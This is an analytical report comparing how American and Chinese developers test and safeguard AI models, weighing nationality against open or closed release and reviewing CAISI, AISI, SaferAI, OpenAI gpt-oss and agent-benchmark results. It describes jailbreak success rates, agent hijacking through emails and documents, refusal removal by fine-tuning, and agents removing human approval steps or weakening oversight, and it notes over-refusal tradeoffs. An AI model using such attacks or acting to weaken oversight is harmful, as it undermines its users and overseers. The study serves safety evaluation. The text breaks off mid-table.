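Publishing weights may also discourage a developer from reporting what its safety tests find. In 2025 Meta published no assessment of its best open models against its own framework, but it later reported that its closed model Muse Spark posed a high risk in biology and chemistry before safeguards. Meta could report this risk and still release the model because it could describe the safeguards around it. If the weights had been public, the same finding would have been an argument against release. Releasing weights may therefore affect whether a company publishes its test results,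 even if it has little effect on whether it writes a framework. But Meta also changed its leadership and California enacted its disclosure law between these releases, so Meta's record is weaker evidence about publishing results than about writing frameworks.

Open developers sometimes publish unflattering results. Lingua Sinica's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek's technical papers report a jailbreak rate for its model up to three times that of comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic and OpenAI. DeepSeek said that a "risk control system" had solved the problem. Such a system covers only DeepSeek's own service, so the published rate matters most to those who host the model themselves. The rate measures how easily users can get past the model's refusals, not how much the model could help an attacker.

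Concordia AI published an evaluation of V4 Pro for DeepSeek in November 2026, which narrows the gap somewhat. But it appeared seven months after the first version of the model, so it could not have informed the decision to release that version's weights.

Even the best American reports have gaps. The institute found no company that had commissioned an independent review of its own safety evaluations. Outside groups did test some of the models, but readers mostly have to trust the developer's account because no one independent has reviewed it. None of the nine reported a human uplift trial for its flagship. Such a trial measures whether people given the model do a dangerous task better than people without it. Anthropic had run trials with the earlier Opus 4.6, and a laboratory called Panoplia had run one on several models, including Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

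### Tests that stay private or go to a regulator

A missing report does not prove that a company ran no tests, as SemiAnalysis acknowledged and DeepSeek's unannounced tests in 2025 showed. According to Arab48, DeepSeek's public description of how it trains its models also mentions safety evaluations and simulated attacks, but gives no results for any particular model. Similarly, the institute records that Z.ai released the same version of GLM-5 that had gone through its final round of safety evaluations, but that details of those evaluations are missing.

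Chinese developers must also file public-facing AI models in a government registry before launch. Qian analysed more than 6,000 records from this registry in *China's AI Landscape*. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI regulation at the Carnegie Endowment, described the filing process as a "battery of testing" that takes companies many hours of staff time (*China's Mythos Moment*, ChinaTalk podcast). A company may therefore have given officials information that it never gave the public.

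However, Sheehan said the overwhelming majority of that work concerns content, such as politically sensitive answers. Qian found that the registry tracks model families rather than individual versions, so DeepSeek's V3 and R1 share an entry. A regulator would learn little from these files about whether a new version could help someone make a pathogen. The Future of Life Institute describes a draft standard from Shanghai that lists dangerous abilities, including deception, self-replication and help with biological weapons, but calls for tests only on cyberattacks.

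It's also unclear who in the Chinese government would receive the results of dangerous-capability tests. China launched its counterpart to the British and American AI safety institutes in February 2025. In June 2025, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest) described it as a network that mainly represents China abroad and advises the government. According to the paper, it did not seem designed to test frontier models itself. These arrangements may well have changed since, as Beijing became more worried about cyberattacks.

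Private testing probably explains part of the gap on dangerous capabilities, and confidential reporting to regulators probably explains less. If the tests were about political content, confidential reporting might explain more than private testing. By counting only what developers publish, SemiAnalysis would miss most of the safety work that Chinese law requires.

The firm's count may also miss results that others publish, because it searched model cards, release notes and technical reports, which come from the developers. The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a state research institute, has released security results for 15 open-source coding models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how CAICT invited companies to register models for testing in June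 and July 2026, after which it would issue certificates and publicise the results. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory has assessed the safety of about 20 Chinese and Western models, according to the newsletter Import AI.

When the developer of an open model says nothing about its safety, outside testing partly makes up for the missing information. Evaluators of a closed model depend on its developer for access, and the developer can restrict what they try. ByteDance's silence about the safety of Doubao, a closed model, may therefore leave the public knowing less than DeepSeek's silence about V4, an open one, even though an undiscovered danger in V4 would be harder to contain.

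Outside tests can't entirely replace the developer's own, since outsiders don't know what the company learned during training. Companies that host an open model also need the developer's test results more than a closed model's customers do, because the hosts have to decide which filters to add.

### Country, release mode or company

Nationality fits the record better than release mode does. Among the institute's nine companies, only the five American ones have both a framework and reported dangerous-capability tests. If nationality made no difference, this match would occur by chance 0.8% of the time (1 in 126). When the companies are grouped by their flagship models in June 2026, five of the six with closed models have both, and none of the three with open models do. A split at least as favourable to closed developers would occur by chance about 4.8% of the time. Counting Meta as open, as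 it was when it first had a framework, raises this to about 17%. As before, these figures assume that the companies decide independently, which they do not.

Alibaba accounts for most of the difference in how well release mode and nationality fit the record. If it had published tests of Qwen 3.5 Max, release mode, but not nationality, would have fit it perfectly.

National law alone does not explain the differences between countries, since the American frameworks came before SB 53 and Mistral had none despite the EU's rules. The American companies also hire from the same pool of safety researchers, and most have promised the same governments the same documents, which could matter more than law. A Chinese start-up could adopt these practices without relocating, as DeepSeek has begun to do, so the present gap may be less permanent than one produced by law.

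The quality of published safety tests and frameworks depends most on the individual company. xAI has the same nationality and release mode as Anthropic but published much less about its models' risks. Mistral made the same promise in Seoul as Meta but had not kept it by June 2026. A developer's country usually indicates whether it has published a framework, but finding out whether the framework is useful requires reading it.

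Like the result from the AI Safety Index, this judgement depends on Alibaba alone. SemiAnalysis could test it with data it already holds, by comparing the closed flagships of Alibaba and ByteDance with the open flagships of the other Chinese developers. If test results had been published noticeably more often for the closed flagships, release mode would deserve more weight than Alibaba's case suggests.

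## What independent tests of the models found

A developer that publishes no safety results may still have trained its model to refuse dangerous requests, and outsiders can check by sending the model such requests. Several groups did this in 2026. Their results mostly concern safeguards, because testing a finished model reveals little about what its developer tested before release or promised in a safety framework.

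### What GLM-5.2 refused

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the American federal testing centre, tested GLM-5.2 soon after Z.ai published its weights in June 2026. The results in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) vary a great deal with the kind of request.

CAISI wrote 30 requests for help with cyberattacks. Each was a single message that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because security staff have legitimate reasons to do much of the same work. GLM-5.2 refused most of them. CAISI then repeated the requests with jailbreaks, trying 30 public ones and keeping whichever worked best on each model. GLM-5.2 still refused most requests, and its answers to the jailbroken requests tended to contain less relevant detail than its ordinary answers.

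CAISI also tested GLM-5.2 on 10 tasks from ExploitBench, a Carnegie Mellon University benchmark in which a model has to turn a known flaw in Chrome's V8 engine into a working attack. The model worked as an agent for up to 300 messages, and CAISI counted how many it sent before refusing. It never refused. CAISI concluded that the model's safeguards do not fully prevent help with attacks "in the absence of overtly malicious framing". The model apparently reacts more to a stated purpose than to the work itself, and people who mean harm have little reason to state their purpose.

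It isn't obvious that the model should have refused these tasks, since security teams write exploits too. Hugging Face had turned to GLM-5.2 in July because a closed model's guardrails got in the way. But CAISI's results don't suggest that Z.ai had found a good way to distinguish defenders from attackers, and the model couldn't check who was asking.

CAISI tested the models on a private set of sensitive biology questions. GLM-5.2 answered fewer of them than the other Chinese models but many more than the American models, and it gave more detailed answers than the American models did. CAISI scored whether the models answered and how much relevant detail they gave, but not whether the answers were correct. The results therefore show that GLM-5.2 is less guarded than the American models on biology, but they don't show whether its answers would help someone make a weapon.

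Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got its best results against hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that an agent reads. None of the public attacks CAISI tried succeeded. When CAISI used an automated system to search for new ones, GLM-5.2 held out longer than the other open-weight models but not as long as the closed American ones. Open developers may well find this protection easier to maintain, because hijacking harms the person running the agent, who therefore has no reason to remove the defence.

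CAISI left the models' trained-in refusals intact and notes that people who have the weights can remove those refusals. It describes its results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the models.

### Why SaferAI found no refusals at all

SaferAI, a non-profit that assesses AI risks, found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive-cyber or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

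The two sets of cyber results mostly agree. GLM-5.2 refused most of CAISI's questions that stated a malicious purpose, but it never refused CAISI's exploit-development work. SaferAI's benchmark tasks, which GLM-5.2 also never refused, are closer to the exploit-development work.

The biology results are harder to reconcile, since GLM-5.2 refused to answer some of CAISI's questions but apparently none of SaferAI's. The most likely reason is that the questions differed. Dual-use biology includes a lot of ordinary laboratory work, and CAISI chose its questions because they were sensitive. CAISI keeps its questions private, so outsiders can't compare the two sets.

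The testers may also have reached the model by different routes. CAISI ran the weights on its own servers, while SaferAI, according to the design firm ZURB, used an API. If that was Z.ai's own API, any filters Z.ai ran there failed to block the tasks. That would matter for comparing release mode with nationality, because a developer that publishes weights still fully controls its own service. Weak protection there would be Z.ai's choice or a result of what Chinese regulators ask for, and publishing the weights could not excuse it. But ZURB's account is second-hand and does not say whose API it was, and other companies also host GLM-5.2.

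Claude's result has a drawback too, since a model that refuses an entire benchmark will also turn away some security teams. Closed models in general are not as well protected as Claude. The Next Web reports that FAR.AI, another non-profit, found hundreds of universal jailbreaks, which work across many subjects, in xAI's Grok 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. xAI and Google can at least patch their models, but until they do, a determined user may get past the safeguards of a closed American model as well.

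### Kimi K3

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July. They found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or carry out other offensive operations.

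Kimi K3 also had more capability that attackers could misuse than GLM-5.2. It scored 32% on the full ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2. It did not achieve arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any program on the target, on any of the 41 tasks, while the most capable models did so on 20 tasks on average. The institutes also tested it on a simulated company network, where a full attack takes 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two strongest closed models succeeded in six and seven.

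The simulated network had no active defenders, and its designers had deliberately included a path to its end. The institutes concluded only that Kimi K3 could attack small and weakly defended companies by itself, once someone had given it initial access and told it to attack. That is still a real ability, and the model's safeguards did not block it.

The assessment describes Kimi K3's safeguards but does not compare them with any other developer's, because the institutes had switched off the American models' system-level safeguards to measure those models' full ability. It therefore does not show that the Chinese model helps attackers and the American ones do not.

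As with SaferAI's test, the institutes may have tested a version on servers that Moonshot controlled, because Moonshot had not yet released the weights when they first published their results. They say that Kimi K3's "hosting setup" limited which tests they could run, but they do not describe the setup. If Moonshot hosted the model, it was able to add filters but either added none or added ones that did not work.

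### How the tests combine country and release mode

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 does compare safeguards between American and Chinese models, but the models differed in several ways at once.

| | American models | Chinese models |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Closed | Open |
| Where CAISI ran them | Through cloud-based APIs | On its own servers |
| Model-level safeguards | On | On |
| System-level safeguards, in safeguard and security tests | On, as for the public | None added |
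| System-level safeguards, in capability tests | Off | None added |

These choices are reasonable for CAISI's purpose because people who download GLM-5.2 get it without filters, while people who pay for Claude get it with filters. CAISI therefore measured how easily the public can misuse each model in the form available to them.

We can't tell from this design what caused the gap, though. Suppose an American model answered 10% of the sensitive biology questions and a Chinese one answered 60%. The American model's filters might account for most of the difference, which would make release mode the cause. Or the American developer might have trained its model to refuse more, which an open developer could also have done before release. The cause would then be the company, or perhaps the country.

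CAISI could separate the effect of the weights from the effect of system-level safeguards. It already turns those safeguards off for some American models when it measures capability, and it could do the same when it asks them the biology questions. Any remaining gap would come from the weights. It could also send the questions to Z.ai's and DeepSeek's own services, which it did not use and which it warns could give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

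The American models were all closed and the Chinese ones all open. Testing an open American model such as gpt-oss on CAISI's servers in the same way would have shown whether the gap tracks openness or nationality.

In the assessment, GLM-5.2 was more guarded on biology than the other Chinese open models tested, DeepSeek V4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. CAISI also thought it was probably more robust against hijacking and jailbreaks. Since all three developers are Chinese and released their models openly, neither nationality nor release mode can account for the differences among them. AISI found a smaller difference between two of these developers' models. Safeguards hardly hindered its cyber tests of GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, but the DeepSeek model occasionally refused.

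### Closed Chinese models and an open French one

Two other studies don't split as neatly, because both include a closed model from ByteDance. *Boiling the Frog* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models as office assistants that could list, read and write files in a simulated workplace. The user began with harmless requests and later asked for something dangerous, such as removing the human approval step from a rule about releasing software. Bisconti and colleagues checked whether the file ended up in an unsafe state, regardless of what the model said.

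They report two measures. The attack success rate is the share of risky scenarios that ended with an unsafe file, so lower is better, but a model that never did anything would get the best possible score. The Safe Agency Score corrects for this. It takes how often the model changes files when the request is harmless, subtracts how often it makes an unsafe change, and multiplies the result by the model's success rate on harmless tasks. A model that never changes files scores zero, and so does one that always makes the requested change, safe or unsafe.

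| Model | Developer | Country | Weights | Attack success rate | Safe Agency Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | Google | US | Closed | 92.9% | 0.0% |
| Seed 2.0 Lite | ByteDance | China | Closed | 87.2% | 6.3% |
| Devstral 2512 | Mistral | France | Open | 50.6% | 10.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | DeepSeek | China | Open | 41.7% | 39.5% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | MiniMax | China | Open | 37.8% | 26.8% |
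| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | China | Open | 25.0% | 41.2% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | US | Closed | 23.1% | 68.5% |
| GLM 5.1 | Z.ai | China | Open | 20.6% | 62.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Anthropic | US | Closed | 20.5% | 45.2% |

The two worst models on both measures are closed, one American and one Chinese. Mistral's Devstral, an open model, also did poorly, but better than both. Among the best performers, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GLM 5.1 each made 32 unsafe changes, though they differ in both country and release mode.

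Bisconti and colleagues grouped the results by the location of the developer's headquarters. They found large differences within the American and Chinese groups and concluded that the provider probably matters more than geography. The averages support this conclusion, with a mean attack success rate of 46% for the three American models and 42% for the five Chinese ones. Whether a model is American accounts for well under 1% of the variance among the nine models.

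They left a systematic comparison of open and closed models to future work, but their figures allow a rough one. The open models average 35% and the closed ones 56%, so on this benchmark the open models look safer. Release mode accounts for about 15% of the variance, barely more than the roughly 12% that a random grouping would. Without the two Lite models, the closed average drops to 22% and the open models look worse, so this comparison is weak evidence about release mode.

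Both Lite models are small and cheap, so their developers may have put less safety work into them. But Claude Haiku, which is also its developer's small model, had the lowest attack success rate of all. Google's larger models might do much better than Flash Lite, which is another reason not to treat one model as representative of its developer.

Release mode may matter less here than in CAISI's tests because Bisconti and colleagues mainly examined how a model behaves when someone other than its developer deploys it in an office. The deployer wants the approval rule to stay in place and can add protection around the model, whether its weights are open or closed. Bisconti and colleagues suggest ordinary controls, such as requiring human approval for changes to sensitive files.

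The software around a model can also make test results misleading. Running GPT-5.3 Codex inside OpenAI's own coding tool cut its attack success rate from 23.1% to 3.8%, but its Safe Agency Score fell to 0.6% because the model had almost stopped changing files. Claude Haiku did slightly worse on attacks inside Anthropic's tool, at 24.4%, than in the researchers' simple set-up. GLM 5.1's rate stayed between 20.6% and 23.4% in three set-ups.

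No model did well in every area. In scenarios about loss of human control over AI, attacks succeeded 93.3% of the time on average, and even the best model, Kimi K2.6, made the unsafe change in 70% of them. GLM 5.1 and GPT-5.3 Codex failed all of them. Bisconti and colleagues think developers may have trained and tested their models more for weapons and hacking than for small edits that weaken oversight.

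The benchmark ran each model through each scenario only once, so luck may account for some of the smaller differences. The paper gives Devstral's score as 50.6% in its main results and 48.8% in its discussion of geography, but the discrepancy doesn't affect the ranking. A more serious limitation is that the benchmark included only one French model, Mistral's Devstral. Devstral's poor score fits Mistral's low place on the scorecards, but it is weak evidence about European law because the paper came out in May, before fines were possible.

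### GPT, Gemini, Grok, Doubao and Qwen

*A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study led from Fudan University in Shanghai, compared five models that handle text and images. Three American models and ByteDance's Doubao 1.8 are closed, while Alibaba's Qwen3-VL is open-weight. In the table, higher scores are better.

| Model | Country | Weights | Standard safety tests | Jailbreaks, text | Jailbreaks, text and images | Compliance with rules |
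|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | US | Closed | 91.6% | 54.3% | 97.2% | 90.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | US | Closed | 88.1% | 41.2% | 75.4% | 73.5% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | US | Closed | 66.6% | 46.4% | 68.3% | 46.0% |
| Doubao 1.8 | China | Closed | 82.1% | 31.4% | 58.7% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-VL | China | Open | 80.2% | 33.4% | 78.9% | 77.1% |

The standard tests are five public benchmarks. For the text jailbreaks, the team applied 30 known attacks to 100 harmful requests and used an automatic classifier to judge how many responses were safe. Compliance is how well a model follows rules such as the EU AI Act.

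On text jailbreaks, Doubao scored closer to Qwen3-VL, the other Chinese model, than to the American models. The two Chinese models scored 31% and 33%, and all three American models scored above 40%. If closed release made models safer, Doubao's score should have been closer to the American ones. Doubao did slightly better than Qwen3-VL on the standard tests, but much worse on compliance and on jailbreaks that involve images. Closed models can only be tested through a service, so Doubao's scores would include the effect of any filters ByteDance applies there, but such filters don't appear to have helped much.

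On text jailbreaks, the study supports nationality over release mode, with American models averaging 47% and Chinese models 32%. On the standard tests the averages are 82% and 81%, and on compliance the Chinese models are one point ahead. The averages are this close in large part because of Grok, which lowers the American average on most measures. GPT-5.2 leads on all four measures, and the gap between it and Grok is larger than the gap between the two countries on every measure except text jailbreaks.

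One poor result lowered Qwen3-VL's average on the standard tests. It scored 45% on a test of social bias, where the four models with detailed results scored up to 99%. Without that test, its average would be 89%, one point below GPT-5.2, four points above Gemini 3 Pro and 23 above Grok. An open Chinese model can therefore refuse plainly harmful requests about as reliably as the best closed American one. Qwen3-VL did much worse against attempts to disguise the request, refusing in 42% of its responses to the text jailbreaks, compared with 81% for GPT-5.2.

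None of the models was robust in the worst case. At least one of the 30 attacks succeeded against GPT-5.2 for 94 of the 100 harmful requests, and against Qwen3-VL for all 100. Results also sometimes differed greatly by language. Under one attack, Grok gave safe responses 97% of the time in English and 3% in Chinese. A study that tests in only one language could easily overrate models from the country where people speak it.

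The team also compared two closed image generators, Google's Nano Banana Pro and ByteDance's Seedream 4.5. Google's model scored 60% on ordinary tests and ByteDance's scored 48%. Under jailbreaks the gap widened, with Google's model scoring 54% and ByteDance's 20%. Release mode can't explain this difference, so it is further evidence of an effect of nationality, or of a difference between the two companies.

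The Doubao results come from the first version of the paper, in January 2026, and a later version covers only the other four text models. The first version also gives Grok the same score, 45.97%, for compliance and for safety judgements in many languages, but ranks Doubao last on the language measure with 51.75%. These results contradict each other, so the table leaves out the language scores. The classifier that judged the jailbreak responses comes from Alibaba, but any bias toward Alibaba's own model did not keep it from ranking next to last on that measure.

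### Capability as a rival explanation

The capability gap between Chinese open models and the frontier has been narrowing. Lower capability alone could explain their weaker safeguards only if they were still well behind.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that leading open-weight models are four to seven months behind the frontier, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. The institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 cybersecurity tasks, ranging from those suited to a technically minded novice to those that need an expert. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, released four months earlier. DeepSeek V4 Pro matched a model five months older. On long simulated attacks, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model released just under seven months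 before it.

The headline range slightly overstates DeepSeek's performance. On the long attacks, its V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the frontier even when it was new. AISI gives the long attacks less weight because it has fewer of them. Its estimate also does not show whether open models will match the large jump in hacking ability that two closed models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026.

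Other testers broadly agree about GLM-5.2. CAISI also put its cyber ability on par with Claude Opus 4.6, and its overall ability on par with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. Irregular's *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* placed it in a similar range on cyber but found that it completed no attacks in a set of long scenarios. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed the US frontier by about eight months across all subjects, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. AISI's estimate was five months, but it tested only cyber skills.

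The gap between open and closed models is as hard to interpret as the gap in safeguards. AISI describes open models as lagging behind closed ones, while CAISI describes much the same results as Chinese models lagging behind American ones. Both comparisons have the same models on each side, so neither can show whether the lag is linked to country or to release mode.

A lag of a few months is too short to explain the missing safeguards. If GLM-5.2 equals Claude Opus 4.6 at cyberattacks, Z.ai faced roughly the same problem that Anthropic had faced in February. CAISI tested Opus 4.6 and other closed models with system-level safeguards on, as the public gets them. GLM-5.2's weights come with no such protection. The two models therefore had similar capability at release but very different safeguards. Henry Papadatos of SaferAI told reporters that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier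 of risk".

Attackers already had models as strong as GLM-5.2 by June, as Z.ai could point out, but those models had filters and account checks and were more expensive. AISI estimated that one long simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. For the price of one Claude run, an attacker could run the DeepSeek model about 70 times, which makes up for some of the difference in capability.

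In the studies that cover more companies, a model's ability also does not predict its behaviour. Bisconti and colleagues found that some of the models that were best at changing files were also the most likely to make dangerous changes. Seed 2.0 Lite had the highest rate of changing files on harmless requests, 93.5%, and a Safe Agency Score of 6.3%. GPT-5.3 Codex changed files almost as often but had the highest score of the nine models.

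The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that Kimi K3 was weak at hacking for its general ability because Moonshot had trained it on Claude's answers. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for offensive hacking, so Moonshot may have had few such answers to copy. This explanation depends on the White House's accusation of distillation being true, and Moonshot could have had other reasons to neglect hacking. If the explanation is right, an American company's system-level safeguards made a Chinese open model less dangerous, and comparing developers could not detect this effect of release mode.

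If capability drives caution, Chinese developers are likely to add protection or delay publication as their models improve. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August before publishing its weights, and that the company acknowledged it would have no control over how people used them afterwards.

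## Companies that release both open and closed models

Several developers publish the weights of some models and keep others closed. Comparing two models from one company holds nationality fixed, along with most of the staff and written policies, so nationality can't explain any difference in how the company tests or protects the two models.

Release mode is not the only difference between a company's open and closed models. The open model is usually smaller and less capable, and the two often come out months apart. The company also chooses which model to release openly and may pick one it already considers safe, in which case lighter testing could be reasonable. A company with a large testing programme for closed models can also use it on an open one with little extra effort. OpenAI's treatment of an open model may therefore be a poor guide to how a company with only open models would behave.

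### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss before publishing it

OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in July 2025 to do more safety testing, as Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel recount in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, and published the weights on 5 August. In the most unusual test, OpenAI imitated an attacker by fine-tuning gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two versions, to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025, *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*). The researchers assumed an attacker who understands machine learning, can collect suitable data and can spend a million dollars or more on computing, but could not train such a model from scratch.

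OpenAI's researchers first removed the model's refusals through reinforcement learning, rewarding it during training when it complied with unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly zero, and the model kept its general abilities. For biology, they then trained it to search the web and to solve problems from biology datasets, including laboratory procedures into which another OpenAI model had inserted errors. For hacking, they trained it on 264 "capture the flag" challenges, in which a contestant breaks into deliberately vulnerable software to find a hidden piece of text.

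OpenAI compared the fine-tuned versions of gpt-oss with o3, a closed model it had judged to be below "High", the level in its safety framework at which a model could, for example, give a novice meaningful help in making a known biological weapon. The biology version of gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's own tests and did worse on the others. The hacking version scored three points below o3 on professional-level challenges, and neither model completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss stayed below High even after hostile fine-tuning.

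Retraining mattered much more in biology than in hacking. The published model refused a set of questions about making biological weapons and scored zero, while the retrained one beat the experts' score. In hacking, gpt-oss refused none of the tasks even before retraining, so there were no refusals to remove. The closed o3 refused only 0.7% of them, so OpenAI's open and closed models were about equally unguarded on these tasks.

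OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved the text it used from several biology datasets. These measures seem not to have worked, because gpt-oss was about as good at biology as o4-mini, a closed model with similar general ability whose training data OpenAI had not reduced in this way. They may have failed because halving some datasets is much milder than the strict filtering that worked in the *Deep Ignorance* experiments.

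OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would give attackers much that they couldn't already download. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model did nearly as well. Two of the three open models in this comparison, Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking, came out while OpenAI was still testing, according to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). Chinese open releases therefore weakened the case for holding back an American one. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of open models could each add only a little risk but together reach a dangerous level, so they recommend that developers also consider absolute risk.

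The tests had other limits. The training data included no real, previously unknown software flaws, and the researchers did not try restoring the filtered biology texts. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. That many attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, but not someone searching a private copy of open-source code for flaws.

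Özcan and colleagues note that DeepSeek and Alibaba published open models of similar capability within weeks, without evaluations comparable to OpenAI's. People have published hundreds of versions of gpt-oss with the refusals removed, so OpenAI's test was realistic at least in assuming an attacker who would remove them.

### What the outside reviewers could and could not check

OpenAI had METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang review its method rather than repeat the fine-tuning, which it says would have taken too many resources. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, 12 of which they considered urgent. OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the urgent ones. METR (2025) made 17 of the 22. OpenAI counts nine of these as adopted, while METR counts eight as carried out and one urgent recommendation as partly addressed.

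The reviewers had limited freedom. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval to publish its account. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, though METR says its conclusions did not change. Reviewers could recommend only changes that OpenAI could carry out within 14 working days. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should publish the weights.

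METR's remaining concern was that OpenAI had not said what would count as High. OpenAI's conclusion depended on comparing gpt-oss with o3, but o3 had already beaten the experts on three of four biology tests. It fell short on ProtocolQA, which tests whether a model can find mistakes in laboratory procedures. Someone who gave ProtocolQA less weight could have judged o3 closer to the High threshold, although o3 also fell short of the experts on a newer test of the same kind. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but it did not share them or explain how it had chosen them.

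Even so, OpenAI's open release received an unusual amount of scrutiny. METR's review comes close to an independent review of safety evaluations, which the Future of Life Institute found at no company in 2026. For OpenAI at least, open release seems to have led to more outside checking of this kind.

### gpt-oss and OpenAI's closed models in ordinary use

The trained-in safeguards of gpt-oss were similar to those of OpenAI's closed models. It came within one or two points of o4-mini on standard requests for forbidden content, did better on a harder set based on realistic conversations, and resisted known jailbreaks about as well. But it was worse at following the system message, the instructions that a host gives a model before the user's first request, when a user tried to override them. Rules in that message therefore give a company that builds a service on gpt-oss less protection than they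 give OpenAI with o4-mini.

System-level safeguards differ more. OpenAI tells businesses they may need to add safeguards to match the protections in its own products. It published a "model card" instead of its usual "system card" because other people would build the systems around the model. It also avoided training the model's written-out reasoning to look harmless, partly so that hosts could monitor that reasoning for misbehaviour.

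OpenAI's framework also helps explain which models it kept closed. In July 2025, weeks before it published gpt-oss, the company treated its closed ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology. The framework requires safeguards that sufficiently reduce such a model's risk, and a developer could hardly enforce them once the weights were published. But OpenAI also kept o3 closed, although it was below High, so the framework can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI sells access to its closed models, which is a sufficient reason not to publish them.

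### The DTap attacks on gpt-oss and GPT-5.2

*DecodingTrust-Agent Platform (DTap)* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how models behave as agents in simulated copies of more than 50 services and environments, such as Gmail and PayPal, across 14 areas of work. In a direct attack, the user asks the agent to do something harmful, usually in a disguised way. In an indirect attack, the user is honest, but someone else tries to hijack the agent through an email, a tool or other material that it uses. An attack counted as successful only if the harm happened in the simulation, for example if money moved.

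The table shows three OpenAI models running in the company's own agent software.

| Measure | gpt-oss-120b (open) | GPT-5.2 (closed) | GPT-5.4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct attacks that succeeded, all areas | 46.5% | 58.8% | 51.0% |
| Indirect attacks that succeeded, all areas | 28.5% | 46.7% | 40.0% |
| Harmless tasks completed, all areas | 36.2% | 80.5% | 85.3% |
| Direct attacks that succeeded, file systems only | 70.0% | 83.6% | 84.0% |
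| Indirect attacks that succeeded, file systems only | 32.8% | 44.3% | 37.5% |
| Harmless tasks completed, file systems only | 61.7% | 80.0% | 85.7% |

The open model, gpt-oss, looks safer on every attack measure, but mostly because it is worse at completing tasks. It completed 4.2% of harmless tasks in customer records and none in travel booking. Chen and colleagues say that it complies with most attacks but often fails to finish them. Overall, its success rate for direct attacks was about 1.3 times its completion rate for harmless tasks, compared with 0.7 times for GPT-5.2 and 0.6 times for GPT-5.4. This is a crude correction, since the attacks may be easier than the harmless tasks, but it suggests that gpt-oss is more willing to do harm than its low attack scores imply.

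The file-system results are a fairer comparison because gpt-oss could do much of the ordinary work there. It scored 70.0% for direct attacks, below GPT-5.2's 83.6%. The same division gives ratios of 1.1 for gpt-oss and 1.0 for both closed models. For indirect attacks, the ratios are 0.5 for gpt-oss, 0.6 for GPT-5.2 and 0.4 for GPT-5.4. In this area, OpenAI's open and closed models seem about equally easy to misuse after adjusting for ability.

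The design may make the closed models look worse than they are. Chen and colleagues refined the attacks against GPT-5.1 in the same agent software, and those attacks probably work better on its close relatives than on gpt-oss. The software also affects the results. Direct attacks on GPT-5.2 succeeded 58.8% of the time in that software but 38.6% in OpenClaw, a different agent program. That 20-point difference is larger than the 12-point gap between GPT-5.2 and gpt-oss, and whoever runs the agent can choose the software for either kind of model.

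Chen and colleagues conclude that agents built on open models are easier to misuse directly. Their main evidence is that DeepSeek V4 Pro carried out 59.6% of direct attacks in OpenClaw, compared with 38.6% for GPT-5.2 and 28.9% for GPT-5.5. But DeepSeek differs from OpenAI in both country and release mode. Comparing OpenAI's own open and closed models removes the difference in country, and it gives much weaker support for the conclusion.

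### Meta from Llama 4 to Muse Glimmer

In about 16 months, Meta switched from mainly open to mainly closed releases and then released an open model again. The table shows what it published under its own safety framework each time.

| Model | Released | Weights | Published result under Meta's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
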